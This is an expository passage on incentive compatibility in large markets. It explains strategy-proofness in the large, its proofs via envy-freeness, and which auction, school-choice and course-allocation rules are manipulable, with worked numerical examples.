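*Asymptotic strategy-proofness* allows a small gain from lying, as SP-L does, but the gain must be small for every possible list of reports, without averaging. Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, define it for rules that give each person one item on the basis of rankings. For any item *a* and any reports by the others, lying may raise a person's chance of getting *a* or something better by at most ε, which must go to zero as the market grows. The bound applies to every utility function that fits the person's ranking, so if utilities lie between 0 and 1, nobody gains more than ε. The numbers of people and copies can grow in any way, not only by replication.

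The uniform-price auction fails this test because in the $100 example one bidder can lower the price at every market size. Of the mechanisms that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L, only the probabilistic serial rule meets the ex post standard.

*Approximate Bayes-Nash compatibility* is weaker than SP-L because it requires honesty to be nearly optimal against only one distribution of reports, which is assumed to be the true one and known to everyone. The pay-as-bid auction shows how little this may guarantee. With the distribution above and two units per bidder, it is an equilibrium in the limit for everyone who values a unit at $6 or more to bid $6. They then receive 8/9 of their orders, and a bidder who values a unit at $10 gains $3.56 per unit ordered, compared with $3 if she bids $7.

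An auctioneer who knows the distribution could therefore shade everyone's bids for them. Bidders report their values, and he bids the reported value or $6, whichever is lower. Under that distribution, no bidder can do better than to report honestly. But suppose the auctioneer has overestimated demand and units sell for as little as $3. The $10 bidder pays $6, when she could have reported a value of $4 and paid $4. This mechanism is Bayes-Nash incentive compatible but still manipulable in the large, because honest reporting is sure to be optimal only if the auctioneer's forecast is right.

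| Criterion | How good must honesty be? | Against which reports? | What must a participant believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | Best at every market size | Every possible list | Nothing |
| Asymptotically strategy-proof | Nearly best in a large market | Every possible list | That the market is large |
| SP-L | Nearly best in a large market | Random draws from any full-support distribution | That the market is large and the others' reports resemble such draws; the distribution may be a wrong guess |
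| Approximately Bayes-Nash compatible | Nearly best in a large market | Random draws from one distribution | The true distribution, which everyone knows, and that the others play their equilibrium strategies |

In the published version, Azevedo and Budish object that Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility assumes shared knowledge and strategic skill that many economists find unrealistic. Under SP-L, two parents may disagree completely about which schools will be popular, and each still has little to lose by reporting honestly.

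Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, think that SP-L and asymptotic strategy-proofness are both too weak. Both limit how much any one person can gain by misreporting, and both rely on people accepting a nearly optimal report. Neither ensures that honesty is exactly optimal for any fraction of the participants. The apple grower, for example, could always gain a little from some small lie. Nguyen and colleagues worry that a mechanism's results may differ greatly from the prediction even if only a small fraction of people misreport.

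They propose *uniform strategy-proofness*, which requires that in a large market, with probability close to one, honesty is a dominant strategy for everybody at once. They also construct a mechanism that satisfies it for allocating bundles such as course timetables. The mechanism counts the people of each type, rounds the counts up to points on a randomly placed grid, and calculates prices from the rounded counts. If the grid points are 1,000 apart and several thousand people report a type, one more report of that type changes the rounded count in only one grid placement out of 1,000. When nobody can change the rounded counts, nobody can change the prices, so a lie can only get someone a worse choice at the same prices. But a coarse grid yields prices that fit the real demand less well, so the mechanism is fully efficient only in the limit.

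Azevedo and Budish defend near-optimality on the grounds that lying well takes effort. If finding out what others want and working out the best lie takes any fixed amount of effort, honesty is the better choice in a large enough market. I expect this argument to fit a parent who applies once better than a bank that bids every week and can use the same research in many auctions.

### The full-support condition

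The full-support condition excludes the bidder in the $100 auction, who is certain of everyone else's bid, and also some bidders who are less certain. Azevedo and Budish imagine a bidder who thinks that each rival will ask for two units, at $100 or $200 with equal probability. There are two units per bidder, as before. She doesn't know which price any rival will bid, but this makes no difference because each of them will want two units at $100 either way. She can still bring the price down to zero with high probability by asking for one unit instead of two.

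Suppose instead that each rival asks for four units, at $100 or $25 with equal probability. The price is $100 if at least half of the bids are high and $25 if not. The price again depends on the majority of a set of coin tosses, which one bidder hardly affects. Honest bidding is nearly optimal even though the distribution contains only two of the possible bids. So a bidder needs uncertainty about demand near the clearing price, and full support is a simple way to guarantee it.

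A critic may object that the condition assumes away exactly the cases in which misreporting helps. Azevedo and Budish answer that such manipulations require extremely detailed information about others' bids, which people in a large market are unlikely to have. Parents ranking schools plausibly lack this information, but that is less obvious for a dealer who handles other bidders' orders.

A further weakness, which the formal definition allows for but does not remove, is that full support sets no minimum for the probabilities. Suppose each rival asks for two units at $100, except for one chance in 100,000 of bidding something else, spread over all the other types so that the distribution has full support. In an auction with 1,000 bidders, there is a 99% chance that every rival makes the usual bid, and a bidder who values each unit at $100 still gains at least $99 on average by asking for one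 unit. With 100,000 bidders, that chance is still 37%. The gain eventually vanishes, but only in an auction far larger than most real ones.

Liu and Pycia argue that full support is typical, though they apply the term to the actual rankings in a market and not to anyone's beliefs. A growing market has full support if at least some fixed share of the population continues to hold each possible ranking. They show that nearly all the possible combinations of rankings in a large market have this property. Their argument counts every combination equally, which is the same as assuming that each person is equally likely to have any ranking, so it gives little reason to expect full support in a town where almost every family wants the same two schools.

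### When nobody knows the distribution

Participants are usually unsure which distribution the other reports are drawn from. A parent may think that a new school will either become fashionable or be half empty, and that the other families' rankings will look quite different in the two cases. She then can't treat those rankings as independent draws, because she would learn a lot about the rest from seeing the first hundred.

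An SP-L mechanism still gives her almost no reason to lie. Suppose she thinks the reports come from distribution *m*₁ with probability *p*₁, from *m*₂ with probability *p*₂, and so on up to *m*ₖ. For each distribution, there is a market size beyond which her gain from any lie is less than ε. Once the market exceeds the largest of these sizes, her gain is below ε under every distribution, so her average gain is too. Azevedo and Budish state the result for finitely many distributions. It also holds for an infinite list, because finitely many of the distributions account for all but a tiny share of the probability, and no gain can exceed 1 when utility is measured from 0 to 1.

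Strategy-proofness in the large lets a bidder in a large market bid truthfully without predicting the clearing price. Suppose a unit is worth $10 to her, and she expects a clearing price of $6 or $8. In the uniform-price auction, she can bid $10, which is optimal at either price. In the pay-as-bid auction, she has to choose between bidding $7, which wins only if the price is $6, and bidding $9, which wins at either price. If she thinks the price has a 70% chance of being $6, bidding $7 is better, with an average gain of $2.10 a unit against $1. If she thinks that chance is 30%, bidding $9 is better, with an average gain of $1 against $0.90.

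SP-L does not guarantee that honesty is nearly optimal for her if she knows the exact counts. For example, if the office published a running tally and she reported last, she could see whether demand and supply were in exact balance.

### Treating groups differently

Many rules are not anonymous. In a *double auction*, where buyers and sellers both submit bids, a seller and a buyer may both value a ticket at $5, but only the seller already owns one, so the same bid must lead to different results for each. School-choice rules often favour applicants who have a sibling at the school or live within walking distance.

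In their *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"*, Azevedo and Budish (2017) extend the definition to such rules. They borrow *semi-anonymity* from Kalai (2004), who used it in *Large Robust Games* to study games with many players. Participants belong to a finite number of groups, and each person's outcome depends on their own report, their group, and how many people in each group made each report. The SP-L inequality stays the same, except that it compares *t* only with types *t′* in the same group, so a seller, for example, may misstate her value but cannot pose as a buyer.

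Suppose a double auction for tickets has two buyers, who value a ticket at $10 and $8, and two sellers, who value theirs at $4 and $3. Because there are two tickets, the price is halfway between the second- and third-highest reported values, so it is $6 and both tickets are sold. If the seller with the $4 value claims that her ticket is worth $7 to her, the price rises to $7.50 and she gains $1.50. With thousands of traders drawn at random, she is very unlikely to affect the two values that set the price, and a seller who cannot affect the price has no reason to misstate her value. The double auction is therefore SP-L for both buyers and sellers.

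For a two-sided matching market, Azevedo and Budish define the groups by sex and a list of traits. Everyone considers people with the same traits equally good partners, though those people may have different tastes. Participants can misreport their preferences, but not their sex or traits. Group sizes are random because a single distribution generates everyone's type, including their traits. Azevedo and Budish mention that one could instead let each group grow at a set rate and draw types within it.

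Other researchers used the grouped definition in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022), where some buyers face a constraint and others do not. Buyers can misreport how much they value the goods but not whether the constraint applies to them. This assumption is reasonable when the organiser can check which group each person belongs to. When the organiser cannot, the grouped definition leaves out a lie that people may well tell. For example, a family might borrow a relative's address to count as living near a popular school. This lie moves the family into another group, so a school-choice rule can be SP-L within every group and still reward it.

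## Why does one participant's influence fade, and how fast?

Checking the SP-L inequality directly would mean averaging a mechanism's results over every possible list of reports, for every full-support distribution and every large market size. Azevedo and Budish proved that every *envy-free* (EF) mechanism is SP-L. A mechanism is EF if no participant prefers another's allocation to their own, whatever the list of reports. An allocation here is the lottery a person faces, so two people with equal chances of one ticket do not envy each other, even though one of them will go without. A designer can therefore avoid most of this work by checking for envy one list of reports at a time, without considering lies or beliefs.

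Mechanisms that break ties by lottery often fail this condition, so Azevedo and Budish use a weaker one. Each participant draws a lottery number between 0 and 1, and higher numbers are better. The mechanism is *envy-free but for tie-breaking* (EF-TB) if, after the draw, nobody envies a participant with a worse number. The simplest example is random priority, which Azevedo and Budish call random serial dictatorship. Participants choose in order of lottery number, highest first, so they can envy only those who chose before them. EF-TB mechanisms are also SP-L.

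The theorem also limits the gain from lying at each market size. For any full-support distribution and any ε above zero, there is a constant *C* such that a lie gains at most *C* · *n*^(−1/2+ε) on average in an EF mechanism with *n* participants, and at most *C* · *n*^(−1/4+ε) in an EF-TB mechanism. Ignoring ε, which can be arbitrarily small, making the market 100 times larger cuts the EF limit to about a tenth and the EF-TB limit to about a third.

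### Envy and influence

The proof, in Azevedo and Budish's (2018) *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"*, begins by splitting the gain from a lie into two parts. Let *c* be the tally of all *n* reports, including the participant's own, and let Φₙ(*t* | *c*) be the lottery that someone who reports *t* faces when the tally is *c*. Because the mechanism is anonymous, nothing else about the reports matters. Let Pr(*c* | *t*) be the probability of tally *c* if she reports *t* and the others' reports are independent draws from *m*. If her type is *t* and she claims to be *t′*, her gain is the sum of

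envy: Σ Pr(*c* | *t*) · {*u*ₜ[Φₙ(*t′* | *c*)] − *u*ₜ[Φₙ(*t* | *c*)]}, and

influence: Σ {Pr(*c* | *t′*) − Pr(*c* | *t*)} · *u*ₜ[Φₙ(*t′* | *c*)].

Both sums run over all tallies. Multiplying them out cancels the terms with Pr(*c* | *t*) · *u*ₜ[Φₙ(*t′* | *c*)] and leaves her average utility from lying minus her average utility from the truth. The envy part is what she would gain by receiving a *t′* reporter's lottery without changing the tally. The influence part is what she gains because her report makes some tallies more likely and others less likely.

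The same split works for a single list of reports, as the three-agent example under the probabilistic serial rule shows. Agent 1 values *b* at 1 and *a* at 0.9, and her honest share is worth 0.75 to her. Agent 2, who reports the ranking that agent 1 is tempted to report, receives half of *a* and a quarter of *b*, which is worth 0.70 to agent 1. Agent 1's envy is therefore −0.05. When she submits that ranking herself, the tally changes, the times at which objects run out shift, and her share is worth 0.80. The influence part is the increase from 0.70 to 0.80, or +0.10, so her total gain is 0.05.

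In an EF mechanism, the envy part cannot be positive, because at every tally a person of type *t* likes her own lottery at least as much as a *t′* reporter's. The exception is when she reports honestly and nobody else reports *t′*. There is then no *t′* reporter to compare her with, so the proof uses an arbitrary lottery instead. The probability of such a tally is (1 − *m*(*t′*))^(*n*−1), which falls exponentially as *n* grows. For a type that one person in a hundred has, it is 37% with 101 participants and about 0.004% with 1,001.

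The pay-as-bid auction fails at this step. At the existing tally, the honest $10 bidder envies someone who bid $7. This envy amounts to $3 a unit, and adding bidders doesn't reduce it.

### How far one report moves the tally

We still need to show that the influence part vanishes. Suppose there are only two types, A and B, and each of the others independently reports either with equal probability. With 101 participants, the number of A reports among the other 100 follows a binomial distribution. The most likely number is 50, which has probability 0.080, the chance of an even split in the coin-toss example. If our participant reports A instead of B, the total number of A reports rises by one, whatever the others report.

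We can measure her influence by adding up the absolute changes in the probability of each total. The binomial probabilities rise from almost nothing to a peak of 0.080 and then fall back, so the changes add to 0.080 on the way up and another 0.080 on the way down, for a total shift of about 0.16. With 10,001 participants, the peak is 0.008 and the total shift is 0.016, so a hundredfold increase in market size cuts her influence to a tenth.

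Her utility can rise by at most half of this shift. The probabilities of all tallies add to 1, so the increases in probability equal the decreases. Since utility runs from 0 to 1, the most she can gain is the sum of the increases, which is 0.08 with 101 participants.

An absurd voting rule reaches this maximum. Suppose 101 club members vote on two dates for a dinner, the date with *fewer* votes wins, and each member cares only whether their preferred date wins. A member who prefers the first date affects the result only if the other 100 votes split evenly. Her date then loses if she votes honestly and wins if she lies. If each of the others is equally likely to vote for either date, lying raises her chance of getting her date by about 0.08. With 10,001 members, it raises it by about 0.008. The rule is still envy-free, because everyone gets the same date, so it is SP-L. Therefore, no bound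 that holds for all EF mechanisms can shrink faster than one over the square root of *n*.

Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that the example also exposes a weakness in the criterion. Any anonymous voting rule is SP-L simply because one vote hardly matters in a large electorate. To separate such cases from markets, they suggest a slightly stronger property, *strict* SP-L. It also requires that, for every type, there is some lie and some distribution against which honesty remains better by a definite margin in the limit. Voting fails this test, but a large uniform-price auction passes because a bidder has a large effect on how many units she receives, even though she has no effect on the price.

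With more than two types, the calculation starts from the probability of each tally. Suppose the final tally contains *c*(*t*) reports of *t* and *c*(*t′*) reports of *t′*. If our participant reported *t*, the others must have supplied one fewer *t* report than the tally shows. If she reported *t′*, they must have supplied one fewer *t′* report. The probability that *n* − 1 independent draws produce given counts is a multinomial probability, which is a factorial term multiplied by the probability of each type raised to the power of its count. Almost everything is the same in the two cases, and dividing one probability by the other leaves

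Pr(*c* | *t′*) / Pr(*c* | *t*) = [*c*(*t′*) / *m*(*t′*)] ÷ [*c*(*t*) / *m*(*t*)].

If a tally contains both types in exactly the proportions that *m* predicts, the ratio is 1 and her report makes no difference to that tally's probability. In the two-type example with 101 participants, a tally of 51 A and 50 B has a ratio of 51/50, so reporting A makes it 2% more likely than reporting B. For 60 A and 41 B, the ratio is 60/41, an increase of 46%, but such a lopsided tally is unlikely.

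Azevedo and Budish turn this into a limit with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its expected value. In this case, the share of a given type among the *n* − 1 draws differs from its probability by more than δ with probability at most 2 · exp(−2(*n* − 1)δ²). Call a tally ordinary if the shares of both *t* and *t′* are within about δ of what *m* predicts. The ratio for ordinary tallies differs from 1 by at most a constant times δ, so they contribute little to the total shift. Hoeffding's inequality makes the remaining tallies improbable whichever report she submits. Together, these two facts give

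total shift ≤ *C*(δ + 1/*n*) + 8 · exp(−2(*n* − 1)δ²).

The proof allows a choice of δ. A small δ shrinks the ordinary part but leaves many tallies outside it. For example, with two equally likely types, 10,001 participants and δ = 0.01, the exponential term alone is 1.08, which is almost useless as a bound because the shift can never exceed 2. With δ = 0.02, the exponential term falls to 0.003 and the ordinary tallies contribute about 0.083, so the upper bound is 0.086, about five times the true shift of 0.016.

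As the market grows, δ has to shrink, but not too fast. If δ is 1/√*n*, the exponential term stays near 1.08 at every market size. If δ is *n*^(−1/2+ε), the exponent grows like *n*^(2ε), and the exponential term soon becomes negligible next to δ itself. The total shift is then at most a constant times *n*^(−1/2+ε), which is the theorem's rate for EF mechanisms.

### What the constant depends on

A slightly different calculation gets rid of ε and makes the constant visible. Let P(*c*) be the probability of tally *c* if all *n* reports, including hers, were independent draws from *m*. The multinomial formula gives Pr(*c* | *t*) = P(*c*) · *s*(*t*)/*m*(*t*), where *s*(*t*) is the share of *t* reports in the tally. The total shift is therefore the average size of *s*(*t′*)/*m*(*t′*) − *s*(*t*)/*m*(*t*) over *n* independent draws. This difference has mean zero, and its average size cannot exceed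 its standard deviation, so

total shift ≤ √[(1/*m*(*t*) + 1/*m*(*t′*)) / *n*].

For two equally likely types, this is 2/√*n*, or 0.20 with 101 participants and 0.020 with 10,001. These are fairly close to the true values of 0.16 and 0.016.

The formula depends on the market size and on how common the two types are, but not on the mechanism. It gives a much weaker limit when the types are rare. With 100 equally likely types and 10,001 participants, the limit on the total shift is 0.14 instead of 0.02. When hardly anyone else would submit a certain report, a single instance of it stands out in the tally, and a mechanism could respond strongly to it. For the same reason, the full-support condition offers little protection when a bidder is almost certain of the others' bids.

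In a school-choice system where families rank 20 schools, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. If all were equally likely, the limit on one family's influence would be useless for any real city. But a real admission rule responds mostly to coarser facts, such as how many families want each school, and one family's influence on those can be small in a city of ordinary size. How useful such limits are in practice depends on the rule and the market.

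Azevedo and Budish note in their appendix that their proof works for any measurable set of bundles, even an infinite one, as long as no utility exceeds 1 and honest reporting never gives a utility below 0. They need this for exchange economies, where a trader could end up with any of infinitely many combinations of goods. The set of types must still be finite, so that every type can have a positive probability.

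### Rules that break ties by lottery

The influence part is the same for EF-TB mechanisms, but the envy part can now be positive. This happens under random priority with the three agents from the earlier example. Agent 1 ranks *b, a, c*, agent 2 ranks *a, b, c*, and agent 3 ranks *a, c, b*. Suppose agent 2 values *a* at 1, *b* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.

If the queue is agent 1, agent 3, agent 2, then agent 2 is left with *c* and envies agent 1's *b* by 0.9. This does not violate EF-TB, because agent 1 drew a better number. Agent 2 also envies agent 1 before the draw. Over the six possible queues, agent 2 gets *a* in three and *b* in one, which is worth 0.65 to her. Agent 1 gets *b* in five of the six, and those chances would be worth 0.75 to agent 2. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that random priority can produce envy of this kind.

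Copying this economy many times removes the envy. There are then as many copies of each item as of each agent, and the three types are mixed nearly evenly in the queue. Two thirds of the agents prefer *a*, so *a* runs out about halfway through. Copies of agent 2 then turn to *b*, which runs out about three quarters of the way through.

| Place in the queue | A copy of agent 2 takes | Worth to agent 2 | A copy of agent 1 takes | Worth to agent 2 |
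|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | *a* | 1 | *b* | 0.9 |
| Third quarter | *b* | 0.9 | *b* | 0.9 |
| Last quarter | *c* | 0 | *c* | 0 |
| Average | | 0.725 | | 0.675 |

At any given place in the queue, a copy of agent 2 does at least as well, by agent 2's tastes, as a copy of agent 1 does. She can envy a copy of agent 1 far ahead of her, but if both types are spread evenly along the queue, equally many copies of agent 2 stand far ahead of copies of agent 1. On average, then, copies of agent 2 do at least as well by their own tastes as copies of agent 1 do.

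Random priority is strategy-proof and therefore SP-L even without the theorem, but the same reasoning applies to any EF-TB mechanism, including those in which people can sometimes gain by lying in small markets. By anonymity, a type *t* person's envy of type *t′* before the draw is an average over all possible draws. The quantity averaged is the mean worth to type *t* of the bundles that *t′* people receive, minus the mean worth to type *t* of the bundles that *t* people receive.

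The appendix limits this difference by cutting the range of lottery numbers into *K* equal slices. A *t* person has a better number than any *t′* person in the slice below, so by EF-TB her bundle is worth at least as much to her as theirs. The appendix can therefore match the *t′* people in each slice with the *t* people one slice above. Only the *t′* people in the top slice, about 1/*K* of their type, are unmatched. If each slice's share of each type is within 1/*K*² of 1/*K*, the average envy is at most 3/*K*. With ten slices, for example, average envy is at most 0.3 if every slice contains between 9% and 11% of each type.

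More slices give a tighter limit but require a more even draw. If *N* people draw numbers, the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* implies that the probability that the share of people below a number differs from its expected value by more than δ anywhere in the range is at most 2 · exp(−2*N*δ²). Making each slice accurate to 1/*K*² requires a δ of 1/(2*K*²), which gives 2 · exp(−*N*/(2*K*⁴)). This is small only if *N* is much larger than *K*⁴, so the number of slices *K* must grow slightly more slowly than the fourth root of *N*, for example as *N*^(1/4−ε) for a small ε > 0. The limit of 3/*K* on envy then becomes a constant times *N*^(−1/4+ε).

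Azevedo and Budish use Hoeffding's inequality again to show that in a large market every type almost certainly has at least half its expected number of members. The limit on envy therefore shrinks at the rate *n*^(−1/4+ε), where *n* is the size of the whole market. The influence part shrinks faster, so the envy part determines the overall rate for EF-TB mechanisms.

This limit is very loose. With ten slices and 166,000 people of each type, the appendix formula guarantees only that envy before the draw is at most 0.33, a third of the utility scale.

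The fourth root comes from the slices, and a direct comparison avoids it. Let V(*l*) be the lowest utility among *t* people whose lottery number is *l* or better. Every *t* person gets at least V at her own number. Every *t′* person's bundle is worth at most V at his number to type *t*, because no *t* person with a better number envies him. V(*l*) lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as *l* rises. At any lottery number, the share of *t* people who drew a lower number may differ from the share of *t′* people who did. The average value of the *t′* bundles can therefore exceed that of the *t* bundles by at most the largest such difference. If each type has *N* members, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that this largest difference is at most about 2.5/√*N* on average.

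With 166,000 people of each type, envy is at most 0.006, compared with 0.33 from the slices. Lottery rules therefore have the same square-root rate as EF rules, so the theorem's slower rate for them is no reason to think they are easier to manipulate.

Azevedo and Budish show that a version of the theorem covers rules that treat groups differently, as long as no participant envies someone *in the same group* with a worse lottery number. A child who lives outside a school's walking zone may envy one who lives inside it without violating this condition.

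### From a continuum to a finite market

In a continuum of traders, one trader's influence is exactly zero, so Hammond's 1979 result needed only the absence of envy. Córdoba and Hammond point out another simplification, that a rule's outcome for one distribution of types does not restrict its outcome for another.

A finite market lacks this separation. Changing one report can move the tally to a neighbouring one, and if the rule's results jump between the two, a participant who knows the tally is on the edge of a jump has a reason to lie. SP-L allows such jumps because the limit on the influence part also limits how much one participant can change the probability that the tally is on the edge.

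Hammond's result also has a converse. Jackson and Kremer (2003), in *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies*, study which allocation rules a designer could approximate ever more closely as the economy grows, using mechanisms that reward honesty. They consider rules that treat people alike if they have the same type and observable traits, and they require honesty to remain optimal even if participants learn the common state of the world. They prove that any rule that can be approximated this way must be envy-free in the limit among people with the same observable traits. In a large economy, a person can get almost exactly what another type gets by reporting that type, so if honesty is nearly optimal for her, she cannot much prefer what the other type gets to her own allocation.

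This makes public goods hard to fund. Suppose a park would cost a town $20 per resident. Half of the residents value it at $50 and the other half at $5, so it is worth building. One resident's report barely affects whether the town builds the park, so each resident mainly cares how their report affects their bill. If one type paid less, all residents would claim to be that type, so in the limit everyone must pay the same. If the park must leave nobody worse off, nobody can pay more than $5, and the town cannot cover the cost.

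Jackson and Kremer also show that limiting envy-freeness is *sufficient* when the organiser can exclude people from the goods, but not when exclusion is impossible. In 2002, McLean and Postlewaite had proved that, under some conditions, designers can approximate almost any rule in a large economy, which seemed to contradict the necessity result. Jackson and Kremer trace the difference to what the participants know. In the earlier model, the others' information together reveals what any one person wants, so nobody can pass for another type, as someone with truly private tastes could.

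For mechanisms that have a large-market limit, envy and SP-L are even more closely linked, because the SP-L condition *u*ₜ[φ∞(*t*, *m*)] ≥ *u*ₜ[φ∞(*t′*, *m*)] means that type *t* does not envy type *t′* in the limit.

### Kalai's large games

Kalai reached a different kind of result about large markets, with a much faster rate. It concerns whether players would regret their choices after seeing what everyone else had done, rather than truthful reporting as such. It applies to any equilibrium of a game with many players, finitely many types and actions, and independent types, in which each player's payoff depends on their own type and action and varies continuously with the proportions of the others choosing each action. For any chosen size of gain, the probability that some player could gain more than that by switching is at most *A* · *B*^*n*, where *B* is less than 1, and this bound falls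 exponentially with the number of players, *n*.

In one of his examples, each player picks one of two computers, I or M. A player receives 0.1 for picking the one they prefer, plus 0.9 times the proportion of the others who pick the same one. Each player is equally likely to prefer either. Everyone picking their favourite is an equilibrium. With two players, though, the picks differ half of the time, and either player would then gain by switching. With more players, someone who prefers I regrets picking it only if fewer than 44.4% of the others pick I. The probability of that is about 14% with 100 others and about 0.02% with 1,000.

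In the dinner vote, the chance that one vote is decisive can fall at a square-root or an exponential rate, depending on whether the two dates are equally popular. If they are, the expected result lies exactly where the outcome jumps, and the chance falls only like one over the square root of *n*. If each of the other members instead independently prefers the first date with probability 0.6, the chance falls exponentially, and an even split among the others has a probability of 1% with 101 members and less than one in a billion with 1,001. The continuity condition excludes the case of equal popularity. Kalai notes that payoffs need to be continuous only near the play that an equilibrium leads people to expect, which would admit the 0.6 case.

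The uniform-price auction in the previous section illustrates both cases. With two units per bidder, average demand at $6 is above supply, and the chance that one bidder can change the price falls exponentially. With 2.25 units per bidder, average demand equals supply, and the chance falls like 1/√*n*. Azevedo and Budish's theorem does not assume continuity, so it covers both cases and has to allow for the slower rate.

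Kalai shows that his equilibria remain approximate equilibria not only in hindsight but also if players move one after another, see some of the others' choices, make announcements or revise their decisions. But like any Bayes-Nash equilibrium, they depend on a commonly known distribution of types.

They can also fail the test of hindsight when people's types are correlated. In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) describe people deciding whether to go out on a night when a television programme of unknown quality is showing. Two thirds of them learn the quality and go out only if the programme is bad. The rest don't learn it, and want to go out only if fewer than half of the others do. The uninformed would therefore rather be out if the programme is good, because most people stay at home, and at home if it is bad. Whatever an uninformed person does is wrong half of the time, however many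 people there are, because the crowd's behaviour depends on the programme's quality, and that uncertainty does not average out. An honest participant in a large SP-L mechanism has little such regret, because honesty is nearly optimal whichever distribution the others' reports come from.

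## Which allocation rules pass the test and which fail?

Azevedo and Budish classified the best-known rules that are not strategy-proof. A rule passes if it is envy-free (EF) or envy-free but for tie-breaking (EF-TB), and fails if even one misreport still benefits an agent in the limit. Strategy-proof rules such as random priority pass automatically, so the table omits them.

| Problem | Manipulable in the large | SP-L because EF | SP-L because EF-TB |
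|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions of identical units | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price | |
| One item per person | Boston, adaptive Boston | Probabilistic serial, Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudo-market | |
| Several items per person | Bidding-points auction, Harvard Business School draft | Generalised Hylland-Zeckhauser | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI) |
| Two-sided matching | Priority match | | Deferred acceptance |
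| Exchange | | Walrasian mechanism, double auction | |

The pay-as-bid auction fails because a bidder who can forecast the clearing price gains by bidding below her true value. Most of the other failures are similar. The participant has a limited resource, such as a first choice, an early pick or a stock of points, and uses it badly if she reports honestly. She can usually predict this if she knows roughly how popular each item is.

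### The Boston rule

Many cities have used the Boston rule to allocate public school places. Each student submits a ranking of schools and receives a random lottery number. In the first round, students take turns in lottery order, and each gets a permanent place at her first choice if one is left. Those still without a place then try their second choices in the same order, and so on. Because the places are permanent, a student who ranked a school second cannot displace one who ranked it first, however good her lottery number.

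Azevedo and Budish use an example with two schools, A and B, each with room for one sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students prefer A and one third prefer B. If everyone reports honestly, A has four applicants per place and B has two. Both schools fill in the first round, so a student's second choice almost certainly won't help her. She has a 1/4 chance of admission if she lists A first and a 1/2 chance if she lists B first.

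Suppose she values A at 1, B at *v* and no place at 0. Listing A first gives her an expected value of 1/4, and listing B first gives her *v*/2, so she gains by misreporting whenever *v* is above 1/2. The odds are the same with 6,000 students as with 600,000. She only has to know that A is about twice as popular as B, which parents can hear from one another.

If lottery numbers run from 0 to 1, a student who lists A needs about 0.75 or better to get in, while a student who lists B needs 0.5. A student who listed A and drew 0.7 gets no place, and she envies a student who listed B and drew 0.6. EF-TB rules this out because the student she envies has a worse number.

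Under the *adaptive* Boston rule, a rejected student skips schools that are already full and applies to the next school on her list that still has room, so she does not waste a round. This rule fails too, because both schools in the example are full after the first round, so skipping does not help.

Increasing the number of schools does not solve the problem either. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega, 2025) considers *n* students and *n* schools with one place each, with random student preferences and school priorities. If everyone is honest, a school fills in the first round unless nobody lists it first, which happens with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, or about 37% when *n* is large. So about 63% of students get their first choice, compared with 50% under random priority.

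Ortega then looks at Nash equilibria, in which no student could do better by changing her own list. In these equilibria, the share of students who get their first choice falls to zero as the market grows, at least as fast as 1/log *n*. Students avoid schools where their priority is too low and apply to schools that will take them. This pushes out other students, who then change their own lists. With 1,000 students, the average student gets her 7th choice under honest reporting and her 145th in the worst equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, the average rank grows only about as fast as it does under honest reporting.

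These equilibria assume that every student knows everyone else's preferences and all the schools' priorities, which is far more than a parent could know, so I would not take the 145th choice as a forecast. But it suggests that the 63% figure, which makes the Boston rule look good, depends heavily on students ranking schools honestly, and the rule gives them reason not to.

### Drafting and bidding for courses

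Harvard Business School has assigned courses by a draft. Students rank individual courses, and a lottery sets the order in which they pick. In each round, they take turns getting their favourite remaining course. The order reverses after each round, and the draft continues until everyone has the required number of courses. Spreading the picks over several rounds is fairer than letting one student choose a whole timetable before anyone else chooses.

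In the draft, an honest student may also use an early pick on a course that would still have been available later. Azevedo and Budish adapt an example from Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon in which each student takes two of four courses. Each course has seats for two thirds of the students, and the students divide equally among three rankings of the courses.

| Ranking | First-round pick | Second-round pick |
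|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | B |
| B, A, C, D | B | C, because A is full |
| A, C, D, B | A | C |

Two thirds of the students pick A in the first round, which fills it. Only one third pick B, so B still has seats until about the end of the second round. A student whose true ranking is B, A, C, D can therefore gain by claiming to prefer A. She takes A in the first round and B in the second, which gives her two favourite courses instead of her first and third. The new pair is better for her under any values that fit her ranking.

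The lie helps her even though her report has almost no effect on when A and B run out. SP-L requires that each of the other 21 possible rankings have some probability, but giving each a tiny probability barely changes those times, so the lie still helps. An honest student of this type envies everyone who ranked A first and B second, including those with worse lottery numbers.

Several other business schools have used a *bidding-points auction*, in which each student divides a fixed budget of points among the courses. The school goes through the bids from highest to lowest and gives each bidder a seat if the course has one left. Students bid honestly when they bid in proportion to how much they value each course.

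Suppose a student has 900 points to bid and values three courses equally. If the lowest successful bid for each course is 600, her honest bids of 300 each win her nothing, but bidding all 900 on one course would have won it. Honest bids can also be higher than necessary. Suppose another student values course X at 500 points and course Y at 400, and the lowest successful bids are 100 and 450. Her honest bids win only X, on which she bid 400 points more than she needed to. Bidding 200 on X and 700 on Y would win both.

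Bidding points for courses creates the same problem as a pay-as-bid auction. A student wants to bid just over the lowest successful bid for each course, so she has to forecast those bids. Her unused points are worthless, whereas a losing bidder for bonds keeps her money.

### Buying with artificial money

The office can avoid this difficulty by spending the points for the students. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed such a *pseudo-market* in 1979 for assigning one item to each person. Everyone reports how much they value each item and receives the same budget of an artificial currency. The office then looks for prices per unit of probability at which supply meets demand when each person buys the best lottery they can afford. It then draws an allocation at random so that each person receives each item with the probability they bought.

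Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone could have bought anyone else's lottery. Nobody therefore envies another person's lottery, which makes the pseudo-market EF and hence SP-L. According to Azevedo and Budish, nobody had formally studied its incentives in large markets before.

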